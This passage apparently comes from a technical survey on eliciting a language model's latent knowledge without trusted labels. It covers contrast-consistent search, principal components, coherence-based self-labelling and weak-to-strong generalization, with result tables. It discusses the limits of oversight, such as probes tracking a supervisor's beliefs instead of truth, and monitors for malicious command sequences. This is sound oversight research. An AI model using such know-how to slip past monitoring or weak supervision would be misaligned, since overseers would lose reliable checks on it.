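The first two parts are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last is large when the scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. So the principal component doesn't ignore consistency, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest, but it also favours any consistent feature with a large variance.

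### Removing distractions before the search

Laurito and colleagues propose to remove distractions before looking for a direction. They average the two activations of each pair, cluster these averages, and then do the subtraction in step 3 separately within each cluster.

In the example, averaging the two activations cancels the entries for truth and for the combination and leaves what both texts share, including the word at the end. The clusters therefore separate "Banana" from "Shed". Within the "Banana" cluster, the combination entry is $+2$ for every "positive" text and $-2$ for every "negative" one, so subtracting the cluster's averages sets it to zero. The truth entry remains because it still varies within the cluster.

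They tested this on Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, again with film reviews.

| Distraction | Method | Usual subtraction | Subtraction by cluster | Probe with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | First principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | First principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

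The random words had made CCS perform worse relative to a labelled probe, and clustering recovered more than half of that loss. Clustering also usually helped in five other models, but with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, it made the results worse when the prompt contained Alice's opinion.

The method depends on the distraction showing up in the averages while the right answer does not. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. It could easily fail with film reviews, for example, because both texts in a pair contain the same review and so share its sentiment. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, subtracting the averages would remove information about the right answer along with the distraction.

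Clustering also did not change the sensitivity to prompts. On a set of true and false claims, the first principal component was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% accurate with an instruction to read claims literally, however the researchers subtracted the averages. A probe trained with labels reached 81% with both prompts, so the information was still present with the plain prompt but harder to find without labels. The method also does not separate a model's knowledge from what a character it is simulating would believe, as Laurito and colleagues stress.

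One of Laurito and colleagues' results favours unlabelled methods. When they repeated the test with Alice's dislike of companies, no CCS probe followed her opinion, even with the usual subtraction. Mistral-7B's own answers about companies fell from 96% correct to 39%, while the first principal component got all of them right. This is better evidence than the absurd Olympics answers that an unlabelled direction can be right when the model's output is wrong. The researchers suspect that the result differs from Chinchilla's because Mistral-7B is ten times smaller and represents Alice's implied opinion less cleanly. If so, probes are more likely to follow such opinions in larger models, which is where weak oversight is mainly a concern.

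### What the search favours

Another reply to the theorems is that gradient descent might favour truth, since it doesn't pick at random among low-loss solutions. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined which solutions it favours. They trained CCS probes on Meta's Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points, with the full loss and with each of its two terms alone. The table gives average accuracies for five datasets where CCS works well.

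| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

These results came mostly from the confidence term. The consistency term contributed little, although the argument for CCS rests on it. A direction along which the activations hardly vary gives every text a probability near 0.5, so it is consistent but uninformative. The confidence term rules out such directions by favouring those with high variance. On film reviews, probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations.

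Training favours salient features. This leads to truth when truth is the main difference between the two texts in a pair. Researchers try to build their pairs that way, but they don't always succeed. CCS averaged 59% on COPA, a dataset about causes and effects in which a model has to choose the more plausible of two sentences. Although nobody had inserted a distraction into this dataset, Schouten and Bloem found that the leading direction separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones, such as gracious guests from hungry guests. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time.

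Even the choice of token can change which feature explains the most variance. For statements about cities, the first principal component separated true from false with 99% accuracy on activations at the answer, but only 51% at the full stop after it. The second component at the full stop was 97% accurate, so truth was still represented there but explained less of the variance.

Schouten and Bloem replace the CCS loss with a calculation that ranks all directions at once and doesn't depend on random starting weights. After the subtraction of averages, the highest-ranked direction is the vector $v$ of length 1 that maximises

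$$-\sum_i (v \cdot x_i^+)(v \cdot x_i^-),$$

where $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the two activations of pair $i$. If one direction scores far above the rest, the pairs probably differ in one main feature. If several score similarly, they differ in more than one, and CCS tends to be unreliable. On one such dataset, its accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the starting weights. A team can use the scores as a warning without any labels, but a clear winner could still be "Banana". In the example, the combination entry contributes 4 per pair and truth only 1.

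A variant of the calculation divides by the variance, which removes the advantage of salient features. In the example, truth, the combination, and any mixture of the two then score equally well, so the score can't be used to choose between them.

### Salience in place of annotator error

The earlier example with reviewers' beliefs shows when it helps to drop the labels. In that example, the activation for a program was $(t, s\,b)$, where $t$ is the truth, $b$ is what reviewers believe and $s$ is the salience of belief. Suppose reviewers misjudge 20% of the programs in each class. A contrast pair consists of the claims that the program is safe and that it is unsafe, and the difference between their activations is proportional to $(t, s\,b)$.

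When $s = 1$, truth and belief vary equally, so the first principal component weights them equally and gives no answer where they conflict. On the programs that reviewers misjudge, the component gives the true answer if belief is any weaker than this, and the reviewers' answer if it is any stronger. The limit stays at 1 however many mistakes the reviewers make, as long as they are right more than half the time. For the difference of means, the limit depends on the labels.

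| Method | Correct on misjudged programs if $s$ is below |
|---|---|
| Difference of means, reviewers' labels | 0.77 |
| First principal component, no labels | 1 |
| Difference of means, correct labels | 1.29 |

When reviewers make systematic errors, dropping their labels therefore helps if belief is a little less salient than truth. If belief is more salient, both approaches fail, and only better labels can help.

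When label errors are random, dropping the labels is usually a mistake. "Banana" and "Shed" were unrelated to the sentiment of the reviews, so a difference of means computed from enough labels would have averaged them out, even with 30% of the labels flipped. Labels that poor still carry information about which feature the team wants. CCS doesn't use that information, so it depends on truth being salient enough to find without it. How often that holds has to be tested on less convenient data, where *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found no technique that performs reliably well.

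## Unlabelled methods compared on harder data

A team without labels can have the model label the examples itself and then fine-tune the model on those labels, instead of looking for a direction. Wen, Ankner and colleagues do this with an algorithm called internal coherence maximization (ICM).

### Labels that predict one another

ICM searches for a set of true-or-false labels that the model can easily predict from one another. For each example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the researchers put the other labelled examples into a prompt and record the probability that the model gives to $y_i$. The whole set of labels then gets the score

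$$U = k \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I.$$

Here $I$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both marked true, and $k$ is a constant that starts at 50. Without $I$, the search could end up giving every example the same label, since identical labels are also easy to predict.

Suppose the current labels mark "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" as true, and the search draws "5 + 5 = 10". The two answers to 5 + 5 can't both be true. The table uses invented probabilities to compare two ways to avoid the contradiction.

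| 5 + 5 = 8 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Probability of each label, given the others | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | −3.3 |
| False | True | True | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.3 |

The search keeps the labels in the lower row, because they fit a concept the model knows. It works as follows.

1. Give about eight examples random labels and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the rest.
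3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, choose the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

Keeping some bad changes early on helps the search escape poor starting labels. The search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 at the first step, and a 2% chance at the thousandth.

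Unlike CCS, ICM has a way to determine which of two groups is "true", because its labels are words whose meanings the model has already learned. In one of Wen and colleagues' illustrations, the model assigns a higher probability to "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" both being true than to both being false.

### Results against correct and human labels

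Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Meta's Llama 3.1 models with three tasks: checking solutions to GSM8K's school word problems, checking answers to TruthfulQA, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives accuracy on new examples. For CCS, the researchers report accuracy for the best layer and the better of the two signs.

| Task | CCS probe | Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's labels | Fine-tuned on ICM's labels | Fine-tuned on reference labels |
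|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |

ICM did almost as well as correct labels and better than crowdsourced human labels. In a further task, the model had to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the model reached 79.7% with ICM and 80.5% with correct labels. This kind of case matters for weak oversight because the model could do the task better than the people who would supervise it.

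ICM's lead over CCS doesn't show that fine-tuning is better than finding a direction, because the two methods also have different objectives. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, trained a probe with an objective modelled on ICM's. It did about as well as CCS on the few datasets they tried, so ICM's objective may add little when used only to find a direction. However, those datasets were easier, and both probes often did nearly as well as one trained on correct labels.

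Better human labels are harder to beat. Wen and colleagues trained two reward models from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet to score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. One was trained on 5,000 comparisons labelled by ICM, and the other on 5,000 with the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. The resulting assistants scored equally well on average, though ICM's was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. The human-labelled reward model was more accurate on average, and it reached 66% on two difficult test sets where most other reward models were close to chance. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, ICM had been ahead by 75.0% to 72.2%, but with weaker Claude models.

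### Simpler techniques that do nearly as well

Shrivastava and colleagues, who include one of ICM's authors, studied which parts of the algorithm matter. Their simplest technique puts a few examples with random labels into the prompt. The labels don't indicate which answers are right, but the examples show the model what kind of task it is doing. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example came within one percentage point of correct labels. On GSM8K, random labels reached about 61% and correct ones about 68%.

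A better technique repeats the labelling. The model first answers questions without examples. It then labels new questions with eight of its own answers as examples, and finally sees up to 128 of those newer answers. The researchers remove contradictions after each round. The table shows how far each technique closed the gap between the untrained model and one given correct labels, across the datasets.

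| Technique | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Repeated labelling without contradictions | 83–100% | 91–99% |

So a large part of ICM's success comes from the model and the task, not from an elaborate search. The random-label result also supports the pretraining argument, at least for prompts. If labels with no information recover more than half of the gap, most of the needed ability must already have been in the model.

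Shrivastava and colleagues also give reasons to be cautious about ICM's figures. On TruthfulQA, ICM's consistency rule uses the correct labels, because it requires all answers to a question that share a correct label to get the same predicted label. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all count as wrong answers to a question about Europe's biggest city that doesn't host a national government. If London is labelled wrong, Saint Petersburg must be labelled wrong too, even if the model has low confidence in that label.

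With the published code, the accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. A team without labels wouldn't have known when to stop. ICM is also slow, because each step runs the model on every example labelled so far. Labelling 256 examples with the larger Llama model took hours, whereas repeated labelling handled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

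With more data, the unlabelled techniques also stopped performing similarly to fine-tuning on correct labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the number of training examples from about 2,000 to 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about ten percentage points. Most of the unlabelled techniques gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. The researchers think the model learns something new from long training on correct labels that it can't learn from its own labels.

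### Why coherent labels can still be wrong

ICM has also worked on questions of value. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used it to train a reward model for moral judgements. The model's accuracy was 71.3% to 75.4%, close to that of one trained on human labels. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, had models predict the opinions of particular groups, such as the most common answer to a survey question in a given country. Llama-3.1-70B was right 71.7% of the time with ICM's labels as examples in the prompt, and 71.2% of the time with correct labels.

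Mahbub and colleagues then changed ICM's labels at random until they were less coherent but equally accurate. Accuracy on the survey questions fell by about eight points, to roughly what the model achieved without examples. Scattered mistakes therefore did more harm than ICM's own mistakes, as Wen and colleagues had found on other tasks.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that systematic errors are worse than random ones. The results probably differ because ICM's labels follow the model's own standard for a correct answer, which was mostly sound on these tasks but could also reflect a popular misconception. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* proves a guarantee for such methods, but it also depends on how well the pretrained model's predictions match the process that generates the correct answers.

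The method helps less where the match is poor. Mahbub and colleagues found no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and a loss for Brazil. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, made worse predictions with ICM-labelled examples than with no examples on three of four datasets.

### Harder tests for prompts and probes

Standard datasets suit unlabelled methods because truth is usually the most salient difference between the examples, about half of the examples are true, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that each lack one of these properties. They used Llama 3.1 8B for most tests, Llama 3.1 70B for questions without an answer, and both for detecting malicious commands. Neither model had any training beyond pretraining.

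| Method | How it works | Labels for training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | Compares the model's probabilities for "true" and "false" | None |
| Random examples | Adds randomly labelled examples to the prompt | None |
| Repeated labelling | Uses the model's earlier answers as examples | None |
| CCS and first principal component | Find a direction from contrast pairs | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Trains on statements that compare two numbers | Easy examples |
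| CCS with easy labels | Adds the loss on easy examples to the CCS loss | Easy examples |
| Ensembles | Combine many random probes or principal components | None, or easy examples |

For comparison, Canavan and colleagues also gave prompts and probes correct labels for the hard task. The unlabelled probes benefited from labels too, because the researchers needed them to choose the layer on which CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K and to pick whichever sign gave the unlabelled probes the higher AUROC.

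### Features more salient than truth

In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The prompt also attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two.

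The professor is right half the time, so even a loss of ten points means following the professor quite often. Suppose a method that is normally 80% accurate copies the professor on a third of the questions and answers the others as before. Its accuracy is then

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 80\% + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 50\% = 70\%.$$

Canavan and colleagues also tried the clustering method of Laurito and colleagues, which had recovered much of the accuracy that CCS lost because of random words. The method made no appreciable difference here. This may be because the professor names a different number each time, so the prompts don't fall into clear groups as they do when each ends in one of two words.

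The other tests used features already in the data. LIAR contains political statements labelled for accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels are unrelated in this dataset. When the prompt asked whether a statement leaned left, the answers from every method mostly followed political leaning, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still agreed more with political leaning than with accuracy, except those from ensembles of principal components.

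Something similar happened with comments from news sites. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except repeated labelling matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the explicitness labels. So a clear instruction often failed to select the intended concept, whether the method read the model's activations or its answers. A team without labels would see confident answers and have no sign that they tracked a different concept.

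### Training data that are almost all safe

Most real code is harmless, so a team trying to detect malicious code will have few malicious examples and won't know which they are. In theory this is a serious problem for CCS, which works best on balanced data. If every solution in the training set is wrong, subtracting the averages should remove the truth signal completely.

In practice, CCS and the first principal component did at least as well on GSM8K when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were, but clearly worse when all were correct. Canavan and colleagues call the good result with all-wrong solutions surprising. Wrong solutions may vary more than correct ones in how wrong they look, which would leave some variation along the truth direction after the subtraction.

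The more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands written mostly by GPT-4o mini. In the safe sequences, the model did an ordinary administrative task. In the malicious ones, it also downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set, and the methods had to rank new sequences by safety.

With 99% or 100% safe training data, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70B model, although its labelled examples were all comparisons between numbers. It never trained on the commands, so their balance couldn't affect it. On the 8B model it reached 0.67, while CCS trained on balanced commands reached 0.75.

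The researchers built the dataset by filtering records of an earlier experiment, in which a weaker model sometimes replaced a suspicious command. The weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so some methods could score well partly by recognising which model wrote the commands. Scores were also low with balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to other salient features such as answer length.

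A few labelled malicious examples might make imbalance much less of a problem. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds of negative examples, rather than the same number as positives, raised the average AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the ratio of negatives to positives hardly mattered. The labels were correct, and Tyagi and Heimersheim note that spam is a simple concept for a language model.

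### Questions without a right answer

Some questions are too hard for the model, or have no factual answer. A useful method would give these a score in the middle. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that people should have a fundamental right to bear arms, and measured what share of the spread in the scores came from the mathematics:

$$\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

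$G$ stands for the scores of the mathematical solutions, $P$ for those of the political opinions, and $\mu$ for the average of each. If solutions score $+2$ or $-2$ equally often and opinions score $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, the share is 94%. If opinions also score $+2$ or $-2$, the share is 50%. The share can fall much lower if a method mainly separates mathematics from politics, because the averages then differ.

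Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none reached a share of 60% without labels for the mixed data. If the two averages are equal, a share below 60% means that the scores for opinions spread at least 82% as widely as those for mathematics. CCS separated mathematics from opinions. Repeated labelling judged mathematics well but ended up marking all the liberal opinions as correct. A probe trained with correct labels for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for the opinions did much better, so the activations contained enough information to identify which answers should get an uncertain score.

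The mixture is artificial, as the researchers say, and a real set of hard questions would probably be harder to split by subject, but false confidence would still be a problem. For example, a code reviewer might rely on a high safety score for a program that the model can't judge.

### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues had two ideas for improving on these results. One was ensembling, which combines many predictors in the hope that some of them track the truth. In the unlabelled version, each new probe gets a weight of $+1$ if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples and $-1$ otherwise. This should tend to strengthen whatever feature most of the probes share, so it offers no obvious protection when that feature isn't truth.

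The other idea was to use easy labels to choose among the features that an unlabelled method finds in the hard data. One version trains a single probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels. Another weights each member of an ensemble in proportion to $e^{(\text{AUROC}-0.5)/0.1}$, with AUROC measured on the easy examples, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one that performs at chance.

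The improvements were real but unreliable. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods whose answers about political statements depended more on accuracy than on political leaning, but they failed to separate explicitness from toxicity in the news comments. On the mixture of mathematics and opinions, a principal-component ensemble weighted by easy labels was not particularly good at ranking the mathematics. Adjusting the random probes to give their scores equal spread made their ensembles worse when the professor's answer was present.

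On malicious commands, with the 70B model and mostly safe training data, methods that combined easy labelled examples with unlabelled ones did worse than methods that used the easy labels alone. The unlabelled examples seem to have shifted the combined methods away from a direction that already worked.

Easy labels can't guarantee success either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge (2026)* proves that a training method with no preference among reliably capable AI agents isn't guaranteed to produce an honest one, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The theorem doesn't estimate how often such training would fail.

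### Prompting compared with probing

Prompts did better on some tasks and probes on others. Only repeated labelling followed the instruction about explicit comments, and only ensembles of probes followed the one about factual accuracy. A probe was best at detecting malicious commands. The comparison slightly favours probes because the researchers used correct labels to choose the probes' layer and sometimes their sign.

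Canavan and colleagues tested neither fine-tuning nor weak-to-strong methods, so their results don't show whether directions work better than either. In place of ICM, they tested repeated labelling in prompts, because it gives labels of similar accuracy with much less computation. As a remedy, they suggest labelling the training data roughly by plain prompting and then balancing the two classes, but they didn't test this, and the rough labels could themselves follow the wrong feature.

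They also didn't include a method trained on people's flawed labels for the hard task, so their results don't show when using such labels is worse than using none.

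## Probes and fine-tuning under the same weak supervisor

Researchers can compare a probe and a fine-tuned model fairly by training both on the same labels from a weak supervisor. When the supervisor is a small language model, many of its errors are systematic. Researchers also have the correct labels, so they can measure how much each method reduces the effect of the label errors.

### GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor

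Burns and colleagues paired small supervisors with larger students, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. One task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered (PGR) |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Typically about half for GPT-4 with GPT-2-level labels |
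| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

The poor result on reward modelling is the most worrying, because developers use reward models to train chatbots on human judgements. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models don't represent this task saliently. Training the student on the conversations first, without any ratings, improved PGR by about 10–20%.

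A change to the loss helped much more on the language datasets. The confidence loss trains the student towards a mixture of the weak label and its own current answer:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat s.$$

Here $w$ is the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes", and $\hat s$ is the student's own probability rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives a program a 0.3 probability of being safe and the student gives it 0.7. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3. With the confidence loss, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so training makes the student more confident in its own answer.

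With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It had little effect or did some harm when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor. The method also relied on knowing the share of "yes" examples, which a code-review team may not know. The researchers had balanced the classes, so they set the rounding threshold to count exactly half of the examples in each batch as "yes".

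### Errors that the student can predict

When label errors are random, a team can decide when to stop training by checking the model against held-out noisy labels. This works less well with a weak supervisor, because the held-out labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the training labels. On the language datasets, stopping when the model scored best against correct labels gave a PGR 10 percentage points higher than stopping when it scored best against weak labels, and 15 points higher than training to the end.

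Burns and colleagues also tested how much the kind of error matters, using probes as both supervisor and student. They took a model's activations on science questions and trained the supervisor on only the first few entries of each activation vector. They trained the student on the supervisor's labels but gave it all the entries, so it could reproduce those labels exactly by using only the first few. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead used correct labels with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

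In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 entries. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. It had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the calculations for a linear probe predict.

Fine-tuning has the same weakness. The researchers added a sentence to every prompt giving the supervisor's answer, which made the supervisor trivial to imitate. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. A model that predicts human reviewers' opinions well could copy them almost as easily.

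### Why a student can beat its supervisor

A student sometimes can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without getting other labels wrong. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) build their theory on this in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They assume that mislabelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours and that the student mostly gives neighbours the same answer.

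Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student has to give the same verdict to all programs in a group of near-copies. If the supervisor mislabels three programs in every group of ten, the student fits the labels best by giving each group the correct verdict, so it is right on every program. If the supervisor instead mislabels every program in three out of ten groups, the student copies those mistakes and is also 70% accurate.

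The student's representation determines which examples are neighbours. In an example from Lang and colleagues, the supervisor is a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can fit this rule perfectly by looking for the same two words, and learn nothing about reviews that contain neither. A linear probe on sentence embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together, did better than the rule on the reviews the rule covered and reasonably well on the others. So a probe can correct a weak supervisor if the activations it is trained on group examples by what matters for the task.

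A student can also learn to use signs that its supervisor can't read. Suppose 40% of programs have only an obvious sign of whether they are safe, 50% have both an obvious and a subtle sign, and 10% have only a subtle one. A supervisor that reads only obvious signs guesses on the last group and gets half of it right, so 95% of its labels are correct overall. Among the programs with a subtle sign, 55 out of every 60 labels are correct. A student that can represent subtle signs can learn what they mean from the programs that have both, and then correct the supervisor's wrong guesses. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes much of the student's gain to such overlapping examples.

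In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove that, with plenty of data, a two-layer student trained by a linear supervisor reaches almost zero error early in training, while its predictions still differ from some of the supervisor's labels. In their experiments, when training continued until the student fitted every label, its error rose back close to the supervisor's.

It would be useful to know without correct labels how much a student has gained. According to *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), the gain roughly equals the disagreement between student and supervisor. For squared error, the reason is Pythagoras' theorem. If a linear student can express the truth and fits the weak labels as closely as it can, then

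$$\text{supervisor's error} = \text{student's error} + \text{disagreement}.$$

A supervisor with an error of 5 and a disagreement of 3 would imply a student with an error of 2.

The formula fails if the student can't fully represent the truth. In the earlier example from Li and Cai, the disagreement is 1 whether training the student increases or reduces the error, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the student is right.

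### When more weak labels don't help

Adding more weak labels can remove the student's advantage over its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a supervisor and a student that are the same kind of linear model, trained in the same way. The student beats its supervisor only when the number of weak labels is in a middle range. Too few labels give the student too little information, and with too many it also learns the errors the supervisor picked up from its own small sample.

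Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that training on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the truth, however much data there is. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of ways of answering, such as different personas. Alignment should make the model use the right persona more often. The weak labels come mostly from the right persona, but they also contain the supervisor's own mistakes.

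Training then balances the model's earlier behavior against the supervisor's, and both are biased. Suppose the correct answer to a numerical question is 10, the pretrained model's answers average 12, and the supervisor's average 11. Any weighted average of the two lies between 11 and 12, so it is still too high. If the supervisor's answers averaged 9 instead, one weighting would give exactly 10, but nobody could find it without knowing the correct answer.

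Another approach, label refinement, shows the weak labels to the strong model and has it write better ones. Somerstep and colleagues prove that this also leaves an error, because the model generally still gives some weight to the wrong personas. They also describe an idealised procedure that converges. It separates the strong model's answers by persona, uses the weak labels only to identify the wanted persona, and takes the answers from the strong model.

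The researchers tried a simple version on GPT-4o mini, with weak labels from four small open models. They clustered the strong model's answers, picked the cluster most similar to the weak labels and fine-tuned the model on it. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy. Ordinary training on the weak labels reduced accuracy, while refinement preserved accuracy but only partly taught the persona.

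The procedure fits the pointing argument, since the labels only select something the model already has. But it needs personas that differ enough to separate, and Somerstep and colleagues doubt that it would be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. It also ends in fine-tuning, so it isn't a reason to prefer a probe.

Their result doesn't contradict Lang and colleagues, who assume that correct labels surround most of the mistakes. Here the supervisor has a bias that neighbouring labels can't correct. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a more optimistic account but finds a similar limit. In its model, weak training brings out a wanted feature that the strong model already has and preserves its other features, but the supervisor's own error limits how precisely the student can learn the wanted feature.

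### A linear probe as the student

Burns and colleagues repeated their language experiments with probes, freezing every model and training only a linear classifier on its final activations. The students again outperformed their supervisors, and the overall trends resembled those for fine-tuning, but fine-tuning gave better results. The supervisors were also probes, so the probe students and the fine-tuned students didn't learn from the same labels.

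Probes may have done worse because the model's final activations didn't represent the answers in a fully linear way. Even with correct labels, a probe averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on weak labels and trained a new probe on its activations with correct labels. This probe reached 78%, clearly better than the fine-tuned model's own answers. Fine-tuning on weak labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, even though the model still repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. A team could fine-tune on weak labels first, then use its trusted labels to train a probe.

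Burns and colleagues found that restricting fine-tuning did not improve on plain fine-tuning. They tried LoRA adapters of various ranks, stronger penalties on the weights, and Kumar and colleagues' method of training a probe before fine-tuning. They also saw no benefit from a loss like the one Liu and colleagues used in their remedy for misleading backgrounds. These trials were preliminary and done without careful tuning, but they count against the pointing argument, because restricting fine-tuning should have helped if having few adjustable numbers protected a student from its supervisor's errors.

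Probes did well at correcting a weak supervisor's mistakes in classifying photographs. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image network from 2012 that classified 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. The probes were trained on AlexNet's labels, using the representations of two newer networks that had learned without labels.

| Frozen network | Probe, weak labels | Probe, correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
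| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The better network produced a more accurate probe but a lower PGR, because correct labels would have helped it more. Comparing networks by PGR alone can therefore be misleading when their ceilings differ.

### The comparison by EleutherAI

The most direct comparison comes from EleutherAI, an open-model research group. Its researchers used Qwen1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, as the supervisor to label data for the student, Llama 3 8B. They used the datasets of Burns and colleagues plus a few others, leaving out four on which every model was almost perfect. On each of the remaining 21 datasets, the student fine-tuned with LoRA adapters beat its supervisor.

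They trained two kinds of probe on the same weak labels, using activations from the middle layer of the unmodified Llama model. One was a logistic probe with a penalty on large weights. The other was a classifier in which the 50 nearest neighbours vote, which uses the activations without fitting a direction. They tried three uses for the probes.

| Use of the probe | What happens | Result against plain weak-to-strong fine-tuning |
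|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The probe answers the test questions itself | Poor on many datasets, occasionally better |
| Filtering | The student trains without the 10% of examples where probe and weak label disagree most | No consistent gain |
| Relabelling | The student trains on the probe's answers instead of the weak labels | No consistent gain |

No probe consistently beat plain fine-tuning, and some had extremely low PGRs. Changing the layer, the penalty or the number of neighbours didn't produce a clearly better version. On most datasets, the nearest-neighbour probe got steadily worse as it used more neighbours. The extra neighbours may have been too different from the example being classified, or the supervisor may have made the same mistake on them.

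EleutherAI's PGR puts probes at a disadvantage because its ceiling is the accuracy of a strong model fine-tuned on correct labels. With correct labels, Burns and colleagues found average accuracies of 72% for a probe and 82% for fine-tuning. If the supervisor were 68% accurate, a probe trained on its labels that did as well as one trained on correct labels would still have a PGR of only $(72-68)/(82-68) \approx 0.29$.

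A low PGR doesn't show that the probes copied more of the supervisor's mistakes than the fine-tuned models did, because the probes could have copied fewer and made more errors of their own. To find out, the researchers would have to count how often each student repeats the supervisor's answer on the examples the supervisor gets wrong. For a team that only wants the most accurate classifier, the result still favours fine-tuning.

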